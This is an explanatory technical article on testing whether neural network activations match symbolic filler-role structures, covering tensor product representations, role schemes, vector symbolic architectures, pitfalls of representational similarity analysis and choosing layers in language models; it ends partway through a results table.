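# Comparing neural network activations with symbolic structures: how to align the two spaces and test the match

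## What it means for a network and a symbolic model to share structure

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. A symbolic model describes the same input as separate elements in named positions, much as a grammarian divides a sentence into subject, verb and object. Comparing the two means asking whether the numbers inside a trained network follow the symbolic model's organisation. Engineers care because nobody writes a network's internal numbers by hand or can interpret them by looking, so a short symbolic description that fits them would help explain them. The question also matters to linguists and philosophers, who have argued since the 1980s over whether a system made of such numbers can handle language without symbols of some kind.

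### Activation vectors, fillers and roles

Each layer of a network consists of units, and each unit holds one number at a time. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) defines the state of a network as a vector with one component per unit. An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. A researcher who runs *n* inputs through the network and records *d* numbers for each gets an activation matrix with *n* rows and *d* columns.

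In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reverse lists of one to six letters. One of these networks reads the letters one at a time and encodes the whole list as 64 numbers. A second component, the decoder, produces the reversed list from those numbers. The test set holds 5,000 lists, so the activation matrix has 5,000 rows and 64 unlabeled columns. The trained network under study is called the target model.

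Smolensky's example of a symbolic structure is the string *aba*, which has an *a* in first position, a *b* in second and an *a* in third. The letters are fillers, the positions are roles, and the string is the set of these filler-role pairs. The set is unordered, since the roles already record the order of the letters. A symbolic description of many inputs is therefore a table with a row for each input, a column for each role and a filler in each cell. Somebody has to choose the roles, however. In the list Q M Z, the role of *Z* could be "third from the left" or "last". A rule for assigning roles, called a role scheme, is a hypothesis about the network and may be wrong.

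### The binding problem

Before the two tables can be compared, the symbolic one has to be converted to numbers. The obvious method, giving each word a vector and adding the vectors, loses word order. If *cats* is (1, 0), *chase* is (0, 2) and *dogs* is (3, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (4, 3). Longer vectors do not help, because a sum is the same in any order. The same problem arises with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and with "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network can tie each element to its position.

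Some tasks do not require a network to represent the order of its input. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters into alphabetical order, a description that ignored input order fitted the activation vectors well. The same description failed for networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave the letters.

One remedy is to give every combination its own vector, so that *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object* are unrelated entries. This atomic pair code does tell the two sentences apart. Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked a version of it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They wrote the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally as a set of features: John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary has exactly the same features. Finer features, such as one for being the agent who loves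 Mary, would separate the two beliefs, but the number of features then grows towards the number of sentences in the language. They also pointed out that *Mary-subject* and *Mary-object* have nothing in common except their spelling.

An atomic pair code for 26 letters and six positions needs 156 vectors. Because the vectors are unrelated, a researcher who knows 155 of them can infer nothing about the last. This lack of relation matters more for what follows than the number of vectors.

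The other remedy is binding, in which a fixed rule computes the vector for a pair from one vector for the filler and one for the role. With 26 letter vectors and six position vectors, the rule gives a vector for every pair, including pairs nobody has observed. Smolensky's rule multiplies the two vectors, and he called the resulting code a tensor product representation. Binding alone does not solve the problem with John and Mary, because the role scheme must still distinguish the agent of the first clause from the agent of the second.

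### Four claims about a network

"The network has symbolic structure" can mean at least four things:

1. A property of the symbolic description can be read out of the activation vectors.
2. The two spaces arrange the inputs alike.
3. The activation vectors can be rebuilt from the symbolic parts.
4. The network's behaviour depends on those parts.

Researchers test the claim about reading out by training a probe, a small model that predicts, say, the first letter of a list from activation vectors. Success on new inputs shows that the information is present, but that information may take up very little of the space. For example, a network might receive two-letter lists in capitals or small letters and represent each list with three numbers: one for the first letter (A is 1, B is 2, C is 3), one for the second, and a third that is 100 for capitals and 0 for small letters. A probe can recover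 both letters without error. Yet AB lies 100 units from ab and only about 2.2 from CC, whereas a symbolic model that ignores case puts AB and ab in the same place and represents AB and CC as having no letter in common. McCoy and colleagues make the general point that successful decoding does not guarantee that the extracted information reflects the overall structure of the space.

Two spaces can also arrange the inputs almost identically while the symbolic parts fail to rebuild the activations. Suppose the inputs are lists of two different letters, and the symbolic model records which letters occur but not their order. The network represents each list with 52 numbers. The first 26 are 1 for each letter present and 0 otherwise, and the other 26 are all 0 except for a 0.01 that marks the letter that comes first. Lists with no letter in common are about 2 apart in both spaces, and lists with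 one letter in common are about 1.4 apart. The lists AB and BA are 0 apart in the symbolic space and 0.014 apart in the network. Any overall score of agreement will be close to perfect because letter order barely affects the distances. But the symbolic model gives AB and BA the same rebuilt vector, so a decoder that has to print the letters in order from that vector will get at most half the lists right.

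This example is artificial, but researchers have raised the same worry. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a survey of work on comparing internal representations, note that similarity methods do not settle whether two representations capture the same information. They add that two systems can become more aligned without behaving more alike.

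An analyst can rebuild a network's activations from a symbolic structure without showing that the network uses that structure. McCoy and colleagues took the vectors that large language models produce at the full stop of a sentence and approximated them from words and roles. They passed these approximations to a separately trained decoder, which printed the sentence, often very accurately. They note that this leaves open whether the language model itself uses the structure, because the behaviour they reproduced was the new decoder's. In an extreme case, a bank of units could store a perfect copy of the list but have no outgoing connections. An analyst could rebuild those activations exactly, even though erasing them would not affect the network's output.

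On Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, a machine is a symbolic system only if its operation depends on the structure of the symbolic expressions it contains. A researcher can test a network for this dependence by intervening on its activations. For example, the researcher edits the activation vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that *clever* belongs to the object, then checks whether the network responds as though the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

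A later claim among the four can be true when an earlier one is false. A network's behaviour may depend on one symbolic property that occupies a single direction in its activation space, while the rest of the space cannot be described symbolically. Activations may also be an exact but stretched version of a symbolic code, so that rebuilding works perfectly even though distances in the two spaces disagree. Whether this second case counts as a mismatch depends on which differences the comparison is meant to ignore.

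### Which differences do not count

Each of the nine two-letter lists over A, B and C can be written as two numbers, using the same numbers for the letters as before and dropping the third number for case. The list CA is then (3, 1). A trained network that held only this information probably wouldn't store it so neatly. Its units have no natural order, so another training run might put the second letter first, or spread each letter over both numbers. McCoy and colleagues compare this to height in metres and height in feet, which differ only by a constant multiple.

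A comparison can reasonably ignore such changes because the next layer's weights can compensate for them. That layer begins by multiplying the code **x** by a matrix of weights *V*. Suppose an invertible linear map *M*, meaning one that mixes and rescales the coordinates in a way that another such map can undo, changes the code to *M***x**. Replacing *V* with *VM*⁻¹ then gives the same result as before, since *VM*⁻¹*M***x** = *V***x**, and the network behaves identically.

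| Change to the code | What (3, 1) becomes | What the change preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two coordinates | (1, 3) | Distances and angles; each number still stands for one letter |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | about (1.4, 2.8) | Distances and angles |
| Double every number | (6, 2) | Angles and ratios of distances |
| Multiply only the first number by 10 (one of many invertible linear maps) | (30, 1) | Parallel lines; sums and differences of vectors |

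People disagree about the bottom row. In the original code, AA is 2 units from both CA and AC. After the stretch, it is 20 units from CA and still 2 from AC. The two codes therefore differ in structure for someone who compares distances, but not for someone who permits every invertible linear map. All such maps preserve the pattern of steps. The step from AA to CA equals the step from AB to CB, because both replace an A in first position with a C.

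McCoy and colleagues, who allow linear maps and a constant shift, state a similar constraint for their left-to-right codes: the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z. An atomic pair code can also satisfy this equation because it too is a sum over pairs. Satisfying the equation is therefore evidence that a representation is a sum of parts, but cannot by itself establish systematic binding.

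"The same structure" has no definite meaning until the analyst says which transformations are permitted, and the more are permitted, the less a match shows. The network that marked capitals with a 100 failed to match the symbolic arrangement, but dividing its third number by a million, which is an invertible linear map, nearly eliminates the mismatch. If any one-to-one recoding is permitted, the comparison is empty, because any nine distinct vectors, one for each list, can be converted into the symbolic code with a look-up table. Even linear maps are too lenient when there are few inputs. If the nine activation vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some linear map will send them to any nine targets.

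*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the survey, distinguishes two ways to compare the structures, measuring and bridging. Measuring scores how similar the two structures are, for instance by comparing pairwise similarities, and the formula for the score determines which changes leave it unaffected. Bridging projects at least one of the spaces into a shared space, and the permitted transformations are those the fitting procedure may choose from.

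### From a challenge to a search

This argument began with Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack on connectionism, as modelling the mind with neural networks was then called. They held that thought is systematic. The ability to think one thought brings with it the ability to think others with related contents, so someone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Symbols with recombinable parts would explain this. *Systematicity redux* presents their challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind's architecture, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a symbolic language of thought, it is no alternative to one. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could implement a symbolic machine.

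Smolensky's tensor product work began as a response to them, and it showed how a designer could encode symbolic structures in vectors. Later writers credit him with raising the possibility that networks could learn such codes unaided. He thought the learning rules of the time were too weak for this, but allowed that it might be feasible "at some future point". He argued that even then somebody would have to explain how the representation worked. Other replies to the challenge followed, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether the proposed models met it.

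Researchers later began to look for codes that networks had learned for themselves. The earliest empirical study that McCoy and colleagues know of is by Monner and Reggia in 2012, and it relied on detailed reasoning about one particular architecture. McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky then offered a more general method in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018). They fitted a tensor product code to the vectors of trained recurrent networks (networks that read their input one element at a time). The fit was very close for networks trained on synthetic data. They were more cautious about sentences, and concluded that the existing training tasks may not be enough to induce robust structure. The 2026 work extends the method to other architectures, including large language models.

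The analyst first writes the symbolic model's fillers and roles as vectors, then picks inputs on which rival descriptions disagree and decides which layer and position to record. The first comparison uses pairwise similarities, which require no fitted map, but small samples and long vectors can inflate the scores, so they need checking. Next, the analyst fits a map from the activations to the symbolic code, then rebuilds the activations from fillers and roles. Several role schemes may rebuild them equally well, so the analyst needs tests that distinguish between the schemes. Interventions come late because editing a single filler or role requires a hypothesis about how the network encodes it. The analyst needs the intervention results to judge how much of the symbolic model the evidence supports.

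## Writing a symbolic structure as vectors

To write a symbolic structure as vectors, the analyst decides which role each filler occupies, picks a vector for every filler and every role, and chooses a rule for binding each filler's vector to its role's vector.

### Role schemes

McCoy and colleagues tried five role schemes on their letter networks. The table applies each scheme to the list Q M Z C and gives the number of roles it needs for lists of up to six letters.

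| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth-to-last | third-to-last | second-to-last | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 21 |
| Wickelroles | #_M | Q_Z | M_C | Z_# | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

A bidirectional role gives the number of letters before the filler and the number after it. A Wickelrole, named after the psychologist Wickelgren, gives the neighbour on each side, with # for the edge of the list. Each side has 27 possibilities (26 letters and the edge), so there are 729 Wickelroles.

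Which lists have parts in common depends on the scheme. The letter *Z* is third from the left in both Q M Z and Q M Z C, so under the left-to-right scheme it contributes the same vector to both lists. Under the right-to-left scheme, it is last in one list and second-to-last in the other, so it contributes a different vector to each. If every list has the same length, though, the first three schemes only give different names to the same positions.

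Smolensky calls a scheme "faithful" if no two structures have the same set of filler-role pairs. Left-to-right roles are faithful for single lists. A bag of words isn't, since Q M and M Q have the same pairs. Wickelroles also fail in some cases. AAA and AAAA both consist of an *A* after the edge, an *A* between two *A*s and an *A* before the edge, because a set counts the repeated middle pair only once.

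Even so, a faithful scheme can do worse than an unfaithful one when a network has to represent two structures at once. If the network adds the codes for AB and CD using left-to-right roles, the sum has *A* and *C* in first position and *B* and *D* in second, so it is identical to the sum for AD and CB. A scheme that records each symbol's right-hand neighbour distinguishes the two pairs, because *A* is "before B" in one and "before D" in the other. Neighbour roles also suit some tasks better than positional roles. The ending of a regular English past tense depends on the sound just before it (*weeded*, *buzzed*, *bussed*), regardless of that sound's position in the word, and Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network for learning past tenses used neighbour roles.

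The number of Wickelroles for sentences grows with the square of the vocabulary, so 10,000 words would need about 100 million roles. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* left them out of its sentence experiments for this reason. It included a scheme based on trees, in which a role is the path from the root to the filler. If a tree groups the digits 3 1 1 6 as [3 [[1 1] 6]], their roles are L, RLL, RLR and RR, where L means "take the left branch" and R means "take the right branch".

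### Tensor products and unbinding

A tensor product representation multiplies every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector. If the filler is (2, 1) and the role is (1, 3), the result is a matrix with rows (2, 6) and (1, 3). Smolensky pictured this as a grid of units, one for each combination of a filler unit and a role unit. The code for a whole structure is the sum of these matrices over its filler-role pairs:

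T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₖ ⊗ rₖ

Vectors with only one number keep the arithmetic short. Let A be 1 and C be 3, and let the roles be r₁ = (1, 0) for first position and r₂ = (1, 1) for second. The list CA is then

3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (4, 1)

and the list AC is (4, 3), so the code preserves order.

To get a filler back, the analyst needs a vector that responds to one role and ignores the others. For first position that vector is u₁ = (1, −1): its dot product with r₁ is 1 and with r₂ is 0. (The dot product multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results.) For second position it is u₂ = (0, 1). Applied to CA, they give

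(4, 1) · (1, −1) = 3, which is C

(4, 1) · (0, 1) = 1, which is A

The vectors u₁ and u₂, called the dual vectors of the roles, are the rows of the inverse of the matrix whose columns are the role vectors. With longer filler vectors, the same operation returns the whole vector instead of one number.

Smolensky proved that this unbinding is exact whenever the role vectors in the structure are linearly independent. Three role vectors with two numbers each can't be linearly independent. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can still be very accurate in practice when the role vectors aren't independent.

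A shortcut avoids computing dual vectors by taking the dot product with the role vector itself and dividing by the squared length of that vector. For CA this gives 4 and 2.5 instead of the correct 3 and 1. The first number is wrong because it includes a contribution from the *A* in second position, an effect Smolensky calls intrusion. The size of the intrusion depends on the angle between the two role vectors, and it disappears when they are at right angles.

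### The toy data set and the matrix W

Later sections use four lists, AA, AC, CA and CC, with the same fillers but with roles at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The symbolic code for a list is then just its two letters written as numbers. To imitate a network that stores this code in a less readable form, the "activations" come from multiplying the code by a matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), then adding b = (1, −1). For CA:

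W(3, 1) + b = (2×3 + 1×1, 0×3 + 1×1) + (1, −1) = (7, 1) + (1, −1) = (8, 0)

| List | Symbolic code | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (1, 1) | (4, 0) |
| AC | (1, 3) | (6, 2) |
| CA | (3, 1) | (8, 0) |
| CC | (3, 3) | (10, 2) |

The four symbolic codes are the corners of a square, and the activation vectors are the corners of a parallelogram. The mapping loses no information, because subtracting b and then applying the inverse of W recovers each code. For example, this takes (8, 0) back to (3, 1).

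These activations have the form W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, which McCoy and colleagues call a linearly transformed TPR. Smolensky's original proposal had no W or b. Adding W lets the analyst choose the filler and role lengths and then convert the result to the network's size. Without W, the filler length times the role length must equal the number of units, so a network with 127 units, a prime number, would require fillers or roles of length one. Another reason for the additions is that a network's next layer can compensate for an invertible linear map, as the previous section showed, and for a constant shift in the same way.

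W need not be invertible. If it adds the two numbers of the symbolic code, AC and CA both become 4 and their order is lost. "Linearly transformed TPR" therefore covers codes that lose information as well as codes that only rearrange it.

The form still rules out a great deal. If E(AA) is the vector for the list AA, the previous section's additive constraint on left-to-right codes becomes

E(AA) − E(AC) − E(CA) + E(CC) = 0

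Each filler-role pair is added once and subtracted once. For instance, *A* in first position is added in AA and subtracted in AC. The shift b also cancels, because two lists are added and two are subtracted. The toy activations satisfy the equation: 4 − 6 − 8 + 10 = 0 and 0 − 2 − 0 + 2 = 0. Smolensky had made the same point about the strings *ax*, *bx*, *ay* and *by*, whose vectors cannot be linearly independent under positional roles, however the filler-role pairs are represented.

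The equation would fail if the network had a third unit that was 1 when the two letters matched and 0 otherwise. The sum for that unit would be 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, so no choice of filler vectors, role vectors, W or b could make a left-to-right TPR fit it. A TPR with wickelroles could fit it, because the four lists would then have no filler-role pair in common. An *A* at the start of AA comes before an *A*, and an *A* at the start of AC comes before a *C*, so these count as different roles. Without shared pairs, the terms don't have to cancel, so the constraint comes from the role scheme as much as from the formula.

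An atomic pair code also obeys the equation, so these four lists cannot show that the binding is systematic. A third letter would help, because if B is 2, systematic binding must put BA at (6, 0), halfway between AA and CA, while an atomic pair code could put it anywhere.

### Codes that keep the same length

Tensor products grow quickly. Binding two vectors of 1,000 numbers gives a million numbers, and binding the result to a third gives a billion, which is awkward for nested structures such as clauses inside clauses. Most vector symbolic architectures avoid this by binding two vectors of length D into another of length D. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) suggests thinking of these bindings as tensor products projected into fewer dimensions. The table lists three of the best-known architectures.

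| Scheme | Vectors | Binding | Unbinding | Combining the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holographic reduced representations (Plate) | Random real numbers | Circular convolution | Circular correlation | Addition |
| Multiply-add-permute (Gayler) | Random +1s and −1s | Multiply matching numbers | Multiply by the role again | Addition |
| Binary spatter codes (Kanerva) | Random 0s and 1s | Exclusive or | Exclusive or with the role again | Majority vote |

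Circular convolution adds up the entries of the tensor product matrix along diagonals that wrap around at the edge. For example, the filler (1, 2, 0) and the role (3, 1, 0) have a tensor product with rows (3, 1, 0), (6, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0). With rows and columns numbered from 0, each diagonal contains the entries whose row and column numbers have the same sum, counting 3 as 0 and 4 as 1. Adding up each diagonal gives (3, 7, 2), where the 7 is 6 + 1 + 0.

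Circular correlation undoes the binding only approximately. Component *j* of its output is the sum over *k* of rₖ times z₍ⱼ₊ₖ₎, where z is the bound vector and the numbering again wraps around. In the example it returns (16, 23, 9), which is the filler (1, 2, 0) multiplied by 10, the squared length of the role vector, plus an error of (6, 3, 9). The error consists of shifted copies of the filler, weighted by how much the role vector overlaps with shifted copies of itself. With only three components, the error is large. Plate draws each component at random with mean 0 and variance 1/D, so for large D the squared length is close to 1 and each overlap is close to 0.

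Multiply-add-permute is simpler. If the filler is (1, −1, 1, 1) and the role is (−1, −1, 1, −1), multiplying matching numbers gives (−1, 1, 1, −1). Multiplying by the role again restores the filler, since 1 and −1 both square to 1. This property causes trouble when the analyst binds fillers directly to each other, because *A* times *A* and *B* times *B* both give a row of 1s. To avoid this, the analyst shuffles the components of one vector in a fixed way before multiplying, which is the "permute" in the name.

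In a binary spatter code, exclusive or puts a 1 wherever two vectors differ and a 0 wherever they agree. This is the same as multiplying them component by component if each 0 is written as +1 and each 1 as −1. The real difference is in how Kanerva's scheme combines several pairs, which is by setting each component to the value that most of the pairs have there.

### How much noise unbinding leaves

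Unbinding one pair in multiply-add-permute is exact, but unbinding a sum of pairs is not. Consider k pairs of random +1/−1 vectors of length D, the situation that *MIMONets* (2023) analyses for values stored under random keys. Writing ⊙ for multiplication of matching numbers, the code is

s = r₁ ⊙ f₁ + r₂ ⊙ f₂ + … + rₖ ⊙ fₖ

and multiplying it by r₁ gives

r₁ ⊙ s = f₁ + (r₁ ⊙ r₂ ⊙ f₂ + … + r₁ ⊙ rₖ ⊙ fₖ)

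The k − 1 terms in the bracket are noise. Each is a random string of +1s and −1s, so every component of their sum has mean 0 and variance k − 1. With five pairs, the standard deviation is 2, twice the size of the signal, so a single component gives very little information about the filler.

The filler becomes recognisable only when the analyst uses all the components together, by taking the dot product of the result with f₁:

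- The signal contributes f₁ · f₁ = D, because each of the D components contributes 1.
- The noise contributes a sum of D(k − 1) independent random signs, with standard deviation √(D(k − 1)).

Dividing the first by the second gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

D / √(D(k − 1)) = √(D / (k − 1))

For D = 1,000 and k = 5, this ratio is √250, or about 16. The correct filler scores 1,000, give or take about 63, and a filler unrelated to f₁ scores 0, give or take about 71. A step called clean-up compares the noisy vector with every filler in a codebook and picks the best match. With these numbers and a codebook of 26 letters, it would almost never pick the wrong letter. With D = 16, the ratio falls to 2 and mistakes would be common.

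Reliability depends on D and k − 1 only through their ratio, so storing twice as many pairs at the same reliability requires vectors roughly twice as long. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) also finds that retrieval accuracy for large sums depends on the ratio of vector length to number of items. The shorter code may therefore save less memory than it seems to. *Graph Embeddings via Tensor Products and Approximately Orthonormal Codes* (2022) compares how many edges of a graph each method can store, and concludes that multiplying matching entries loses capacity in proportion to its compression, so it offers no real saving in memory.

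*Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) uses such codes to study language models. It gives each of 2,996 concepts a vector of 4,096 random +1s and −1s. It encodes "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to peso" by multiplying the vectors for *Denmark* and *krone*, multiplying those for *Mexico* and *peso*, and adding the two products. The concept vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. The cosine between two of them averages 0, with a spread of 0.02, close to the 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016 expected by chance.

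### Why these codes are linearly transformed TPRs

McCoy and colleagues state that all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of linearly transformed TPRs. The convolution example already contains the reason. Every number in the bound vector was a sum of certain entries of the tensor product, and a matrix can compute such sums. For vectors of length 2, the tensor product written out as a list is

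(f₁r₁, f₁r₂, f₂r₁, f₂r₂)

where the subscripts now number the components of one filler vector and one role vector. Two choices of W turn this list into two different binding rules:

| Rows of W | Result | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) | (f₁r₁, f₂r₂) | Multiply matching numbers |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0) | (f₁r₁ + f₂r₂, f₁r₂ + f₂r₁) | Circular convolution |

Because W is linear, applying it to a sum of tensor products is the same as applying it to each product and adding the results. The same W therefore works for a structure with any number of pairs. This argument holds for every binding rule that is linear in the filler and in the role separately, so a good fit by a linearly transformed TPR does not identify which of these codes the network resembles. The section on symbolic models that fit equally well covers this problem.

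The same W can also be written to act on the tensor product of sparse vectors, which are mostly zeros. *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2020) shows that multiplying the dense counterparts of these vectors is a linear function of the sparse vectors' tensor product. In the extreme case, each of 26 letters and six positions has a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The tensor product of a letter and a position then has a single 1 among its 156 entries. W has 156 columns, each holding the finished vector for one pair, so multiplying the tensor product by W selects the column for that letter and position.

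However, this second construction can reproduce an atomic pair code just as easily, because nothing in it requires the columns to be related. A linearly transformed TPR constrains the pairs only if the filler or role vectors have so few dimensions that some pairs' tensor products are weighted sums of others, as happened when B had to fall halfway between A and C. With higher-dimensional vectors, an analyst needs another check that the binding is systematic, such as predicting pairs withheld from the fit.

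The inclusion also depends on plain addition, and the majority vote in binary spatter codes is not linear. For example, four three-letter lists might start with AA, AC, CA and CC and end in the same letter. In one component, written with +1s and −1s, the final letter might contribute +1, while in each of the first two positions *A* contributes +1 and *C* contributes −1. The plain sums are then 3, 1, 1 and −1, and the additive constraint holds: 3 − 1 − 1 + (−1) = 0. A majority vote turns the sums into 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the constraint fails: 1 − 1 − 1 + (−1) = −2. Bronzini and colleagues take the sign of each component after adding, which has the same effect. Users of Plate's scheme often divide each summed vector by its length, which also breaks the constraint because the divisor differs between lists.

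## Choosing the inputs and the activation vectors

Two different symbolic models of a network can be equivalent on every chosen input. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", *spy* is both the subject and the second word. If every sentence follows this pattern, the subject is always the second word, and no analysis of those sentences can show which of the two roles the network uses.

McCoy and colleagues built their simplest sentence set on this pattern, combining 80 subjects, 16 verbs and 80 objects into 102,400 sentences. Unlike positional roles, grammatical roles leave out the two occurrences of *the*, but this makes no difference because a word that never changes only adds a constant, which the shift b can supply.

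To separate grammatical role from word position, they wrote rules that generate several types of sentence, including passives, sentences with a relative clause, and sentences with a clause beginning with *when*, *after* or *before*. In "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", *runner* is the third word and *sailor* the ninth. Moving the *after* clause to the front makes *sailor* third and *runner* ninth, but both keep their grammatical roles.

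Word lists need similar care. Their lists had three to five nouns, so the third word was not always the last. No list repeated a noun, because one of their role schemes identifies each word by the word before it, and a repeated noun could make that ambiguous.

### Comparing the rival models first

An analyst can look for such problems before recording any activations by computing the similarity of every pair of planned inputs under each rival model, then correlating the models' similarities with one another. A simple measure of similarity is the number of filler-role pairs that two inputs share. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", leaving out *the*, any two inputs share the same number of filler-role pairs under grammatical roles as under positional roles, so the two models' similarities correlate at exactly 1.

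Adding an adjective to some of the sentences separates them:

1. The spy helped the poet.
2. The poet helped the spy.
3. The tall spy helped the poet.
4. The tall poet helped the spy.

| Sentences compared | Pairs in common, grammatical roles | Pairs in common, word positions | Same length? (1 = yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
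| 2 and 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In sentence 3, *tall* shifts every later word by one position, so sentences 1 and 3 share three grammatical pairs but no positional pairs. The correlation between the grammatical and positional columns is now −0.12.

The sentence-length model in the last column correlates at 0.93 with the positional model, so these four sentences would be a poor test of whether a network represents word position or merely sentence length. Adding sentences such as "The spy helped the tall poet" would help, because they are as long as sentence 3 but keep *spy* in second place. Other trivial models to check are the number of words two sentences share and the template that generated them.

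The correlation between two rivals also indicates how well the wrong one can score. If a network's similarities match model 1 perfectly, their correlation with model 2 equals the correlation *r* between the models. If the network correlates with model 1 at only *a*, its correlation with model 2 can lie anywhere in the range

*ar* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *r*²))

With *a* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.9, the range is 0.72 to 0.99, so the wrong model could score higher than the right one. With *r* = 0.2, the range is −0.12 to 0.50. These ranges do not include sampling error, which depends on the number of inputs and is covered in the section on sample size.

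### Confounds that nobody listed

The check only covers models that the analyst has thought of. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) examines how other regularities in the inputs affect RSA. RSA correlates the pairwise similarities of the same inputs in two systems.

In their simplest example, two systems compare points on a plane. One uses the distance between the points and the other uses the angle between them, seen from the origin. For points clustered around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the two systems' similarities correlate highly, because the clusters are far apart and also lie in different directions. For points clustered around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the correlation is low, because the cluster centres are still 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction. Neither system has changed, so the difference in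 correlation comes entirely from the inputs.

They then trained image classifiers on photographs in ten categories, after adding to each photograph a single pixel whose location revealed the category. The networks classified perfectly when the pixel was present and performed near chance without it. The researchers had placed the pixels so that categories close together in a normally trained network had pixels close together in the image. When the test images contained the pixel, the RSA score between a pixel network and the normal network was about as high as between two normal networks. It was much lower when the pixel locations followed some other arrangement.

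Networks that relied on a small patch in the image also matched recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain area involved in recognising objects, as well as normally trained networks did. That comparison used averages for eight categories. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, compared all 3,200 images individually, and the patch networks scored higher than the normal ones.

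They had tuned the pixel locations to produce this result, but in their last experiment they placed the pixels by hand, following only the natural grouping of the categories, with animate things near each other and faces nearer to other faces than to bodies. The resulting networks matched recordings from human brains as well as normally trained networks did. A confound may therefore produce a match just by following the obvious grouping of the inputs. Sentences have such confounds too. Passive sentences contain *was* and *by*, so a network that registered only those two words would group passives together, much as a grammatical model does.

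The experiments show that such a confound can produce a high score, but Dujmović and colleagues planted the confounds themselves, and the brain recordings came from images without them. They accept that their results do not establish whether confounds explain any published finding. They recommend testing on more varied data and using "controversial stimuli", inputs for which rival models make different predictions. They also think RSA is more useful when one of the two similarity matrices comes from an explicit hypothesis, as it does when testing a symbolic model. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, argue that an alternative method, measuring how well a network predicts brain responses, is not a good measure of alignment either.

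Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued in the 1990s against the view that the pattern of similarities is the representation, which would mean that two systems with the same pattern represent the inputs alike by definition. One person might represent a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same coordinates for both people, but they think of it differently. Dujmović and colleagues add that even under this view the comparison depends on the inputs, since the same two systems can have matching patterns on one set and different patterns on another.

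Yamins and Nayebi (2026) are more optimistic about comparing networks. In *Contravariance Theory*, they argue that a harder task has fewer solutions, so networks that solve it are more likely to resemble each other. The pixel networks are consistent with this, because finding one pixel is an easy task. Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of their claim for networks without redundant units. If a linear map and a shift convert one network's final layer into the other's, the earlier layers also match, down to individual units, apart from rare exceptions. But the theorem assumes a match on all the task's inputs, which a small confounded test set cannot establish. They also leave open whether real networks satisfy the other conditions.

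### Which layer and which token

A large language model divides text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and computes a vector for every token at every layer. GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, produces 288 vectors for the six tokens of "The spy helped the poet.", not counting the initial word vectors.

Some of these vectors cannot represent the whole sentence. In the language models that McCoy and colleagues studied, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the vector for *spy* contains nothing about the later word *poet*. They chose the vector for the full stop, the first token by which the model has received the complete sentence. Earlier studies had also found that punctuation marks carry information about the preceding text, including its sentiment. In each of seven models, they recorded the full stop's vector at five depths: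 the first layer after the initial word vectors, the last layer, and roughly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through.

They had a similar problem with their small Transformers, which produce one vector per letter. Each vector probably needed to hold only its own letter, so it would reveal little about how a network combines several letters. They therefore built a version whose decoder could read only the vector at the first position. The encoder passes information in both directions, so training could pack the whole list into that vector.

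With the language models, the researchers couldn't assume that the vector at the full stop encoded the whole sentence. They tested this first by giving the original vectors to the decoders that would later receive the rebuilt ones. The decoders were six-layer Transformers, trained separately for each model, layer and type of input. An output counted as correct only if it matched the original sentence word for word.

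| Input | Exact reproduction from the full stop |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb-object sentences | 100% at every layer of every model |
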